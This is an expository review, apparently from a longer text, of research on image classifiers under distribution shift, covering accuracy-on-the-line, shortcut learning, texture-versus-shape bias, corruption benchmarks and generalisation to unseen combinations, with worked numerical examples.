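Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra analyse which images models get wrong. According to Baek and colleagues, this analysis assumes that a weaker model seldom gets an image right that a stronger model gets wrong. If so, the stronger model will usually also be more accurate on a new mixture of similar images. This suggests that the relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted images should no longer hold when models rely on different cues.

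### When the line breaks

The relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted images depends on how the models differ, as an invented example with cows and camels shows. Suppose the ground indicates the correct animal in 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the shifted ones. Each classifier relies on the ground in some share of the pictures and on the animal in the rest. Its skill is how often it is right when it relies on the animal.

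| How the classifiers differ | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill rises from 60% to 90%, and all go by the ground in a fifth of pictures | 66% to 90% | 50% to 74% | Rising line |
| All have a skill of 90%, and use of the ground rises from none to all | 90% throughout | 90% to 10% | Vertical line |
| All have a skill of 80%, and use of the ground rises from none to all | 80% to 90% | 80% to 10% | Falling line |

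All three rows use the same images and the same shift, so a rising line among one group of models doesn't rule out a falling line among another.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked for patterns in how accuracy on familiar and shifted images is related. They took ImageNet-trained networks of nine designs, trained each network further on one of 36 datasets, and tested it on others with the same labels. This gave over 31,000 networks and 172 pairs of a training dataset and a shifted one.

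A clear rising line appeared for only some of the pairs. In others the points formed a vertical line, because the networks had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on shifted images. This happens when several cues fit the training data equally well and only some of them hold after the shift. The vertical lines don't simply show that the in-distribution test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, because the networks that did best changed almost at random between pairs. Some pairs gave a horizontal line near zero, because nothing the networks had learned carried over, and others gave a shapeless cloud.

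Wenzel and colleagues never found a trend across models in which shifted accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. They concluded that choosing the model with the best in-distribution accuracy is still a good strategy. Among the measures they could compute from the training dataset's own test images, in-distribution accuracy was the best single predictor of shifted accuracy. Accuracy on other shifted datasets was a better predictor, so a labelled sample from even one other source is useful.

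Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that studies like this one can miss cases where accuracy on shifted images falls as accuracy on familiar images rises, because of the models they include. Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their training, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer from ten random starts for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained last layers in sets of 24, with an extra loss that discouraged the layers in a set from relying on the same features.

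For nearly all of the ten networks, the ordinary models formed a line along which shifted accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, though they covered a very narrow range of in-distribution accuracy. The more varied models covered a wider range and showed the decline clearly. For some networks, shifted accuracy rose and then fell, peaking before in-distribution accuracy did. Teney and colleagues then kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The falling lines disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found.

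Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy can hide the pattern in the same way. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose makers reported no correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. The makers had tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy, and all of them scored between 98% and 99%, a range so narrow that a correlation would be very hard to detect.

Teney and colleagues found, to varying degrees in four of five further datasets, that models with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on shifted ones, but they say it is difficult to estimate how common this pattern is. They expect the two accuracies to rise together under mild shifts such as ImageNetV2. As shifts get larger, more of the cues that help in training become misleading. It then becomes more likely that models with similar accuracy on familiar images will differ on shifted ones, or that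 accuracy on shifted images will fall as accuracy on familiar images rises. In the most extreme shifts, hardly any useful cues remain and every model does badly.

Wrong labels in the training data can also turn a rising line into a falling one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, used satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label, and trained more than 400 networks with and without random errors in the labels:

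| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Relation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Rising |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | Perfect | Falling |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | Imperfect, for example after stopping early | Rising, but weaker |

If a training photograph of a camel is labelled "cow", nothing about the animal supports the label, so a network that fits it perfectly has to use some incidental detail of the photograph. Sanyal and colleagues call such details nuisance features. These features do little harm on new images from the same source, but a distribution shift can change many of them in a harmful direction at once.

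In a linear model, suppose the classifier gives weights of at least τ to k nuisance features, and the shift moves these features against the classifier by a weighted average of γ. The score for the correct class then falls by at least τ · γ · k on average. If τ · γ is 0.05, a classifier that uses 10 nuisance features loses 0.5 and one that uses 100 loses 5. An image that scored 3 before the shift keeps its correct label in the first case and usually loses it in the second.

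In the simulations with label errors, classifiers trained on larger sets used more nuisance features, and in-distribution accuracy rose while shifted accuracy fell. Without label errors, both rose. When the direction of the shift was nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weights, shifted accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy even with label errors.

A corruption probability of 0.5 is extreme. The check of ImageNet labels described earlier found far fewer errors, and in a similar experiment on coloured digits, the line also sloped upward when there was little label noise. Labels collected automatically from the web may be much worse than ImageNet's, but these experiments don't show how much noise would make the line slope downward for a large web-trained model.

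### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

Where the line holds, users could predict a model's accuracy on their own images from it, but fitting it requires labelled images from the new source. Baek and colleagues found a way to fit it without those labels, using agreement, the share of images that two networks classify the same way.

Researchers compared how often pairs of networks gave the same label on familiar images and on shifted ones, using more than 20 test sets and hundreds of networks. Where accuracy followed a line on the probit scale, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. One can therefore estimate accuracy on images from a new source without labelling them, by running several networks on the images, fitting the line to the networks' agreement, and applying it to each network's known in-distribution accuracy. On datasets where agreement followed a line,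 the average error of these estimates was at most 2 percentage points.

The agreement and accuracy lines don't always match. On ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network with 76% accuracy on the original test set, it predicts 66% on ImageNetV2, while the accuracy line predicts 64%. On CIFAR-10.2, for a network with 95% accuracy on the original test set, the agreement line predicts 88% and the accuracy line 84%. Other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, sometimes had straight agreement lines too, but these differed from their accuracy lines. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match more closely for neural networks.

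Scattered agreement is a reason to distrust the method's prediction, and users can check for it without any labels. On Camelyon17, for example, a line accounts for only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement.

But a neat agreement line does not guarantee that accuracy follows the same line. In the earlier proof, networks give the same answers for drawings under both labelling rules, so they agree equally often, but their accuracy can be high under one rule and low under the other. Networks that have all learned the same shortcut may also agree with one another and be wrong. The method depends on real shifts resembling the ones Baek and colleagues tested.

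Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to rank models without any images from the new source. Their score compares a model's output probabilities for pairs of familiar images:

score = 1 − (average squared difference within related pairs) / (average squared difference within random pairs).

Related pairs are photographs of the same class or chest X-rays of the same patient at different visits. If the averages are 0.3 and 1.2, the score is 0.75. A high score means the model's answers depend more on what the image shows than on incidental differences.

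For 27 ImageNet models, ranking by this score gave almost the same order as ranking by ObjectNet accuracy (rank correlation 0.984). The score also carried information beyond ImageNet accuracy on all five natural-image test sets. For 44 chest X-ray models, its rank correlations with performance were 0.84 to 0.86 on three outside collections. The score predicted results on these collections no better than in-distribution performance did, with linear correlations of 0.71 to 0.76 against 0.79 to 0.83. On a fourth collection, which covers only pneumonia, the rank correlation was 0.31, and restricting the score to pneumonia raised it to 0.66.

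Across the chest X-ray experiments, the score ranked models better than the agreement method, but the agreement method is mainly meant to estimate accuracy. A hospital can't tell from a ranking whether even the best model is good enough. The score also doesn't depend on the new source, so it gives the same ranking for every shift unless someone adapts it, as with pneumonia. Wenzel and colleagues found pairs of datasets where the order of the models on one was almost unrelated to their order on the other, so no single ranking can be right for every dataset.

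### Failures behind a high average

Shifted accuracy is usually an average over a whole test set, so a model can lie on or above the line and still fail in a particular region of image space. Suppose 200 of 10,000 shifted test images show cows on beaches. One model gets 40% of these and 70% of the other images right, so its overall accuracy is 69.4%. A stronger model gets none of the beach cows right and 80% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 78.4%. If it had matched the weaker model on beach cows, it would have scored 79.2%. A difference of 0.8 points would hardly be visible on a plot of hundreds of models.

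Testing regions separately can reveal such failures if someone has labelled the regions. Miller and colleagues did this for the satellite images, using each model's accuracy in the part of the world where it did worst, and still found a line. Smaller regions may not follow one. Teney and colleagues cite a study by Gal Kaplun and others that found a subset of CIFAR images, named CIFAR-10-Neg, on which models with higher overall accuracy do worse.

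## Experiments that change texture, background or image quality

New photographs differ from the old ones in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why accuracy falls on them. Editing an existing photograph avoids this problem. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cow in a meadow "cow", but labels it "boat" after someone replaces the meadow with water and leaves the cow's pixels unchanged. The new background must have changed the label. Both pictures show the same cow, so the error can't be due to a harder-to-recognise animal.

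Editing one feature of an image can also change others. For example, pasting a cow onto water changes the background but also leaves an unnatural outline around the cow. To separate these effects, an experimenter can paste the same cow onto a different meadow, which produces the same kind of outline but keeps the grass background.

### Why training finds shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when stars and moons could appear in any of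 the four positions, because it had learned to go by position.

A small calculation shows why training can favour one of two equally reliable cues. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The ground gives a strong signal, g = 4y, and the animal a weaker one, a = y. The classifier computes a score u·g + v·a and answers "cow" if it is positive. Both weights start at zero. For every training picture, the score in favour of the correct class is m = 4u + v. With the usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), each training step changes the weights by

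change in u = η · 4/(1 + e^m), change in v = η · 1/(1 + e^m),

where η is the step size. So u is always four times v, and the ground contributes 16 times as much to the score as the animal does. When m reaches 5, the ground contributes 4.71 and the animal 0.29. The steps are by then about 75 times smaller than at the start, so the weight on the animal hardly grows any more. For a cow on sand, the score is 0.29 − 4.71 = −4.42, and the classifier answers "camel".

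Even if the ground indicates the wrong animal in 5% of the training pictures, its weight initially grows 3.6 times as fast as the animal's. Those pictures would eventually correct this simple classifier, but a large network can also reduce its loss on them by memorising them.

In this example, the easier cue is the one with the larger numbers. According to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, which cues are easy for a real network depends on its architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so it could not have used the positions of the stars and moons as easily.

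### Texture against shape

The best-known claim about shortcuts in ImageNet networks concerns texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which texture and shape indicate different classes. They used a style-transfer program to redraw objects from 160 photographs with white backgrounds, giving them the fine patterns of 48 texture pictures. This produced 1,280 pictures, including a cat with elephant skin.

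Ten people and four ImageNet-trained networks assigned each picture to one of 16 classes. All four networks had recognised the original objects and textures, so a network that called the cat an elephant had at least recognised that cat in its ordinary form. The shape share is

(answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture),

which leaves out answers that match neither.

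| Who classified the pictures | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

For the experiment in the last row, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn pictures had a shape share of 81%, compared with 22% after training on the ordinary ones, so the low share came from the training images and was not a fixed property of the architecture. A network has little need to learn overall shape to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures. One that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five answers 70% of the time, compared with 10% for the same design on the redrawn pictures.

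Later studies dispute how much researchers can conclude from the shape share. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the elephant skin fills the whole picture, including the background, while the cat fills only part of it. The human participants also answered by clicking icons showing the outlines of the classes, which may have steered them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background, which raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as stylised training raises them on the original pictures.

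The shape share doesn't show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape share of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20%. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their labels instead of the 16 classes. On the original pictures, only 4% of the networks' answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, so the share describes a quarter of their answers. People also often disagreed about which textures the pictures contained. Studies differ in how they average the shares. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, reports the median of the shares for each class.

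Kim and colleagues replaced the conflicting pictures with 6,000 pictures that each contain only a shape cue or only a texture cue. They scored a network on each cue by averaging 1/r over the pictures, where r is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all the labels. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. Networks with higher scores on both shape and texture tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy.

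These new measurements have weaknesses too. Because they don't put shape and texture in conflict, they measure what a network can recognise, which may differ from what it relies on when both cues are present. The measured balance between shape and texture also depends on the 20 classes that Kim and colleagues picked. And they judged their pictures partly by whether certain training methods raised the shape preference as expected, so finding that increase isn't independent evidence that those methods raise it.

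Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83% when they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the object's parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. With a modern training recipe, the network kept 62% on the same 6 by 6 test. They conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape.

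However, the edits were not equally strong. By the paper's own measures, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates hard edges that ordinary photographs don't have. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much local shape matters relative to texture.

The results are compatible, because a network may classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify correctly without texture when shape remains. The early ImageNet networks, unlike people, tended to classify the conflicting pictures by texture, but this doesn't show that they needed texture to recognise ordinary photographs. The cues that matter also vary with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more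 on texture.

Newer networks with broader training seem to favour shape. Kim and colleagues tested three versions each of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. All six had a statistically significant shape preference on the new pictures, but only the three DINOv2 networks and one OpenCLIP network did on the older ones. Among the networks that Burgert and colleagues compared with people, those trained on both images and text were the most similar to people in which image features they relied on.

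### Swapped backgrounds

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Context also affects people, who recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but people lose much less accuracy than networks do when that context is missing.

In 2020, Kai Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of randomly chosen classes. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background separately from any effect of cutting and pasting. Networks were less accurate with random backgrounds, and they could often identify the class from the background alone.

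Waterbirds builds the misleading relationship into the training set. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another, as Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, describe. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Counting the training, validation and test pictures together, the four groups are:

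| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 6,220 | 2,905 |
| Waterbirds | 831 | 1,832 |

Birds on the "wrong" background are much rarer in the training set than in these totals, so a classifier can do well in training by using mostly the background.

Average accuracy can hide this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. Suppose landbirds on land make up 73% of the pictures, waterbirds on water 22%, landbirds on water 4% and waterbirds on land 1%. A classifier that gets 99% of the birds on matching backgrounds right, 80% of the landbirds on water and 60% of the waterbirds on land has an average accuracy of

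0.95 × 99% + 0.04 × 80% + 0.01 × 60% = 97.9%,

but a worst-group accuracy of 60%. The lower figure is what matters to someone photographing ducks in a field. It is also less precise, because it comes from fewer pictures. With 100 pictures in the worst group, its standard error would be about 5 points.

Waterbirds is a very simple case, with two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. Mussard and colleagues used style transfer to make datasets with up to 400 combinations of subject and style, and the ranking of methods meant to remove shortcuts changed as the number of combinations grew.

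### Noise, blur and bad weather

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Classifiers tested on ImageNet-C must not have been trained on these corruptions.

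Some corruptions do more harm than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error.

| Network | Error on clean photographs | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% |
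| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean photographs fell by 45% but the mean corruption error fell by only 23%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean photographs. If AlexNet got 80% of foggy photographs wrong and ResNet-50 got 60% wrong, the ordinary corruption error would be 75%, but the relative one would be (60 − 23.9)/(80 − 43.5), or 99%, because fog would have raised both networks' error by about 36 points. By the relative measure, networks had made practically no progress since AlexNet, so better networks were more accurate on corrupted photographs mainly because they were more accurate on clean ones.

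Averaging accuracy over severities can also hide a sudden drop. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) tested networks on handwritten digits with gradually increasing noise. The networks that did best at one noise level could lose more than 10% of their accuracy at a slightly higher one. Training on heavy noise protected against mild noise, but training on strongly rotated digits could lower accuracy on slightly rotated ones.

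### People and networks on distorted pictures

Human accuracy on a distorted picture shows how recognisable it still is. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory and compared them with those of three ImageNet-trained networks on 12 types of distortion. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise to limit further processing in the brain. The networks did about as well as people on changes of colour, slightly worse on low contrast, and much worse on strong noise, blur and rotation. The networks' errors also became skewed towards certain categories, and with strong noise ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

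The networks hadn't been trained on these distortions, so Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained new ones on distorted pictures. Each new network beat people on the distortion it was trained on, so the architecture could handle it. But the benefit mostly didn't carry over to other distortions. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise.

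Training on more varied images didn't fix this. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, with one type of noise left out, correctly classified 11% to 14% of images with that noise. Guessing would get 6% right, and a network trained on that noise got over 70%.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on pictures restyled as paintings did better than one trained on ordinary pictures on nearly every distortion except blur, although its training included none of them. Adding the stylised pictures to ordinary ImageNet training lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%. They attribute the improvement to the network's greater use of shape. But stylised training also exposes a network to a wide variety of colours and surface patterns, and Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that this may help even when the network's use of shape doesn't change.

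The gap in accuracy between people and networks has since narrowed and in places reversed. Robert Geirhos and others reported in 2021 that the best networks, mostly those with much larger training sets, matched or beat people on most of the distortions they tested. The errors still fell on different pictures. The usual measure of this is error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

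where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a network each get 80% right independently, they agree on 68% of pictures. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Two classifiers can thus have the same accuracy and a κ near zero.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, a large collection of web images, so ImageNet-C may no longer test unfamiliar regions for models trained on LAION. They made six stranger distortions, including mosaics built from other pictures, bent vertical lines and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. These were also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose chat models from 2024. But the best of the 58 vision models they tested matched or beat the best of 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

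This is better evidence of transfer than a high score on ImageNet-C, though the comparison depends on the distortions chosen. Li and colleagues set the highest severity so that either people or one particular network would do no better than guessing. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) found that larger networks and larger training sets did not necessarily make models more robust to corruptions. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* reports that CLIP models adapted to a new task could lose a great deal of accuracy under a mild shift that was rare in their original training.

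### From edited pictures to ordinary ones

An edit that isolates a cause can also produce an image that would not occur naturally. Cats with elephant skin do not exist, so misclassifying an image of one may not reduce a network's accuracy in use. How much a weakness matters depends on how often it comes up. A distortion that raises the error rate on affected images by 50 percentage points, but affects one image in 10,000, adds 0.005 percentage points to the overall error rate.

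Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to new photographs, so artificial corruptions are an unreliable guide to natural shifts. Later test sets are designed to be more realistic. For example, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues describe one that uses the three-dimensional layout of a scene so that fog and blur can depend on distance.

The usual test procedure is also artificial, because the classifier cannot adapt to a corruption from one picture to the next. A camera with a frosted lens produces a series of frosted pictures, and a classifier could adjust to them even without labels. Some researchers quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore argue that benchmarks such as ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications.

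## Experiments with unfamiliar poses and combinations of factors

A cow's pose, its lighting and how much of it is visible can all change at once. A training set may contain cows lying down, cows behind fences and cows at dusk, but no picture of a cow lying down behind a fence at dusk.

### The combinatorial argument

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, argue that no dataset can be large enough to represent all combinations of factors. Their example is a graphics program that draws a single object from 13 settings, including the camera position, the lighting and the object's texture. With 1,000 possible values per setting, the program can draw 10^39 different images. By comparison, a person who sees 30 images a second sees about a billion (10^9) a year. Scenes with several objects, which can partly hide one another, have far more combinations.

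A thousand values per setting is so fine that many of those 10^39 images would look identical to a person. But even eight factors with only ten values each give 100 million combinations per object, or 100 billion for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition. WebLI-100B would supply only one image per combination, even if its images were spread evenly. With two more such factors, at least 99% of the combinations would have no image.

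The same problem affects testing, because a random test set contains few rare combinations. Yuille and Liu therefore recommend searching for the worst cases. They don't expect the problem in areas such as medical scans, where an organ's surroundings vary little. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum.

After someone pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in a jungle, a network identified the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird. The network probably used the context as a shortcut, since people carry guitars more often than monkeys do and jungles contain more birds than guitars.

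A learner may not need an example of every combination. Eight factors with ten values each have only 80 values in total. If the correct score for a class is the sum of one contribution from each factor, the learner needs a single baseline score plus nine differences per factor, or 1 + 8 × 9 = 73 numbers. If pairs of factors can also interact, each of the 28 pairs adds 9 × 9 = 81 more.

| What can affect the correct score | Numbers to learn |
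|---|---|
| Each factor separately | 73 |
| Factors and pairs of factors | 2,341 |
| Factors, pairs and triples | 43,165 |
| Any combination of all eight | 100,000,000 |

A learner that assumes the right structure could learn from about as many well-chosen images as it has parameters to fit. The combinatorial argument is therefore weak if the factors interact only weakly.

Yuille and Liu expect part of the solution to come from compositional models, which represent an object as parts joined by rules. They cite one that recognised distorted, overlapping letters much better than standard deep networks did. In their view, a standard network works more like a dictionary of image patterns. It can interpolate between patterns it has seen, but can't go far beyond them.

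### When a value is missing altogether

Separating the factors may not help if one value of a factor never occurs in training. *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization* (Tsotsos and Luo, 2021) explores this case with a thought experiment about a machine that sorts LEGO bricks. The bricks pass one at a time under a fixed camera in constant light. With 6,800 combinations of brick and colour, three resting poses and 72 rotations on the belt, there are 1,468,800 possible images.

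They assume that a network trained on all these images makes fewer than 18 errors per million, which is LEGO's manufacturing standard. They then remove one value of one factor from the training set and estimate the new error rate by reasoning about what the network could fill in from the remaining images.

| Missing from training | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| Red, blue or yellow | 16.7% |
| Green, black or white | No increase |
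| One size | 1.9% |
| One rotation on the belt | No increase |
| One resting pose | 12.0% |
| One group of shapes | 0.65% |

Leaving an in-plane rotation out of the training set does no harm, because a program can create it by rotating the other training images. However, rotating images of a brick photographed only from above cannot show its underside.

Several of the other estimates are questionable. Tsotsos and Luo argue that a network could construct green, but not yellow, from other colours because yellow is a primary colour. Yet a digital camera records yellow as strong red and strong green with little blue, so it is unclear why yellow would be harder to construct. They estimate a 12% error for a missing pose by assuming that 132 unusual bricks fail in all three poses. If those bricks failed only in the missing pose, the error would be about 4%. The figure for shapes seems to be an arithmetic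 error, since their own counts give 1.9%.

These corrections don't affect their main point that the required accuracy determines whether a gap in the training data matters. An error of 0.65% would be excellent for sorting holiday photographs, but it is about 360 times the factory's limit.

### Held-out combinations

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested networks on combinations of category and viewpoint that were missing from training, although every category and every viewpoint appeared in it. They arranged images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. For iLab, a collection of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, the grid had six categories, such as bus and tank, and six viewpoints. They held out six cells for testing, one in each row and each column. A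 network might therefore be trained on tanks from five viewpoints and buses from the sixth, then tested on tanks from the sixth.

They varied how many of the other 30 cells they used for training but kept the number of training images at 70,000. Each cell supplied about 3,900 images when they used 18 cells, and would supply about 2,300 if they used all 30. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint.

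Spreading the same number of images over more cells substantially raised accuracy on the held-out cells. It somewhat lowered accuracy on new images from the training cells, presumably because the task had become more varied. Madan and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits at different positions and sizes, and with realistic computer-generated street scenes of five car models.

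Adding cells also makes the training set more likely to contain a view close to the held-out one. To rule this out as the cause of the improvement, Madan and colleagues started with the cells closest in angle to the held-out ones and then added more distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out cells still rose.

Network design also mattered. Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did much better on the held-out combinations than a single network with shared layers. The shared network did equally well or slightly better on familiar combinations, so testing only on those would have missed the advantage of separate networks. Size doesn't explain the difference, because separate networks with an eighth as many units still beat an enlarged shared one.

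Madan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the last convolutional layer. Each unit there produces an activity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for each image. For a unit that responds to category, let â be its average activity for its preferred category and ā its average for the others. They define

selectivity S = (â − ā)/(â + ā)

invariance I = 1 − (highest − lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints)

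specialisation = √(S · I).

Suppose a unit's activity averages 0.9 for one car model and 0.1 for the others, and varies only between 0.8 and 1 as the preferred car turns. Both S and I are 0.8, so its specialisation is also 0.8. Another unit prefers the same car but responds mainly to its front. Its activity ranges from 0.2 to 1 and averages 0.6. Its S is 0.71 and its I is 0.2, so its specialisation is 0.38.

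Typical specialisation and accuracy on held-out cells both rose with the number of training cells and were higher in the separate networks. This is a correlation, since nobody changed the units' specialisation directly to see whether accuracy would change too.

For digits at different positions, success also depended on pooling, a step that averages each feature over the whole picture and so makes position matter less. Without pooling, a ResNet-18 did no better than a trivial baseline at recognising digits in held-out positions, so it had not learned from the data alone that moving a digit doesn't change which digit it is.

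### Recombination, interpolation and extrapolation

Madan and colleagues spread their held-out cells evenly over the grid. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, held out whole ranges of values or combinations. They trained more than 2,000 models of 17 kinds to predict the factors behind an image, such as an object's position, size and colour. The four datasets contained flat shapes (dSprites), simple objects in a coloured room (Shapes3D), photographs of objects on a robot arm (MPI3D) and generated faces that varied in age, smile and hair colour (CelebGlow).

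In every case, about 30% of the images were used for training and the rest for testing. The table shows the four ways of dividing them, using the 32 horizontal positions in dSprites (numbered 0 to 31) as an example.

| Test | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random sample | All the others |
| Recombination | At least one factor near the low end of its range, such as position 0, 1 or 2 | No factor in those low ranges |
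| Interpolation | Gaps in the range, such as positions 2, 7 and 11 | At least one factor in a gap |
| Extrapolation | Only values up to a limit, such as position 24 | At least one factor beyond its limit |

The score for each factor is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the factor),

which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a model that always answers with the factor's average.

On the robot-arm photographs, scores fell sharply in all three shifted tests. On Shapes3D, the models largely succeeded at recombination and interpolation but failed at extrapolation. On the faces, recombination and interpolation also lowered scores only slightly.

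Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier than the robot-arm pictures because its wall, floor and object are nearly always in the same part of the picture, so a model can read each colour from a fixed spot. In the robot-arm pictures, the model first has to find the object. Computer-generated versions of the robot-arm scenes gave similar scores to the real photographs, so the use of photographs doesn't explain the difference.

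This was a severe test of recombination. In dSprites, every training image had at least one of three factors near the low end of its range, so a shape near the centre of the picture appeared in only 4 of its 40 orientations. Failure with such uneven coverage is compatible with the better results obtained when combinations were spread more evenly.

When a value lay outside the training range, the models mostly gave an answer inside it. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

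r = |predicted value − training average| / |true value − training average|.

If the training positions average 12, the true position is 30 and the model predicts 21, the prediction is 9 above the average and the true position is 18 above it, so r is 9/18, or 0.5. Most ratios were below 1. On every dataset except the faces, models of different designs made similar errors, with correlations of at least 0.57 between their predictions.

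These failures matter less for image classification than for predicting the factors themselves. A model that has never seen a position above 24 has to output a number it was never trained to output, whereas a classifier only has to output the same label, "cow", when the cow is unusually far to the right. Tests in which only one factor was outside the training range are closer to classification. In those tests, the models predicted the other factors almost as accurately as in the random test, although the results varied more between models.

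Adding noise, blur and erased patches to the training images didn't improve average extrapolation. Methods designed to represent each factor by a separate number did worse than ordinary supervised networks. When Schott and colleagues gave the final stage of these models the true factors as input, it scored almost perfectly on nearly all the tests, so the difficulty lay in extracting the factors from the pixels.

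### When recombination must work

A small example shows what a learner has to assume to predict an unseen combination. Suppose the correct score for "cow" is the sum of one number for the animal and one for its pose. A standing cow scores 5, a cow lying down scores 3 and a standing camel scores −4. The score for a camel lying down is then fixed:

−4 + 3 − 5 = −6.

If the animal and the pose can interact freely, the three known scores reveal nothing about the fourth.

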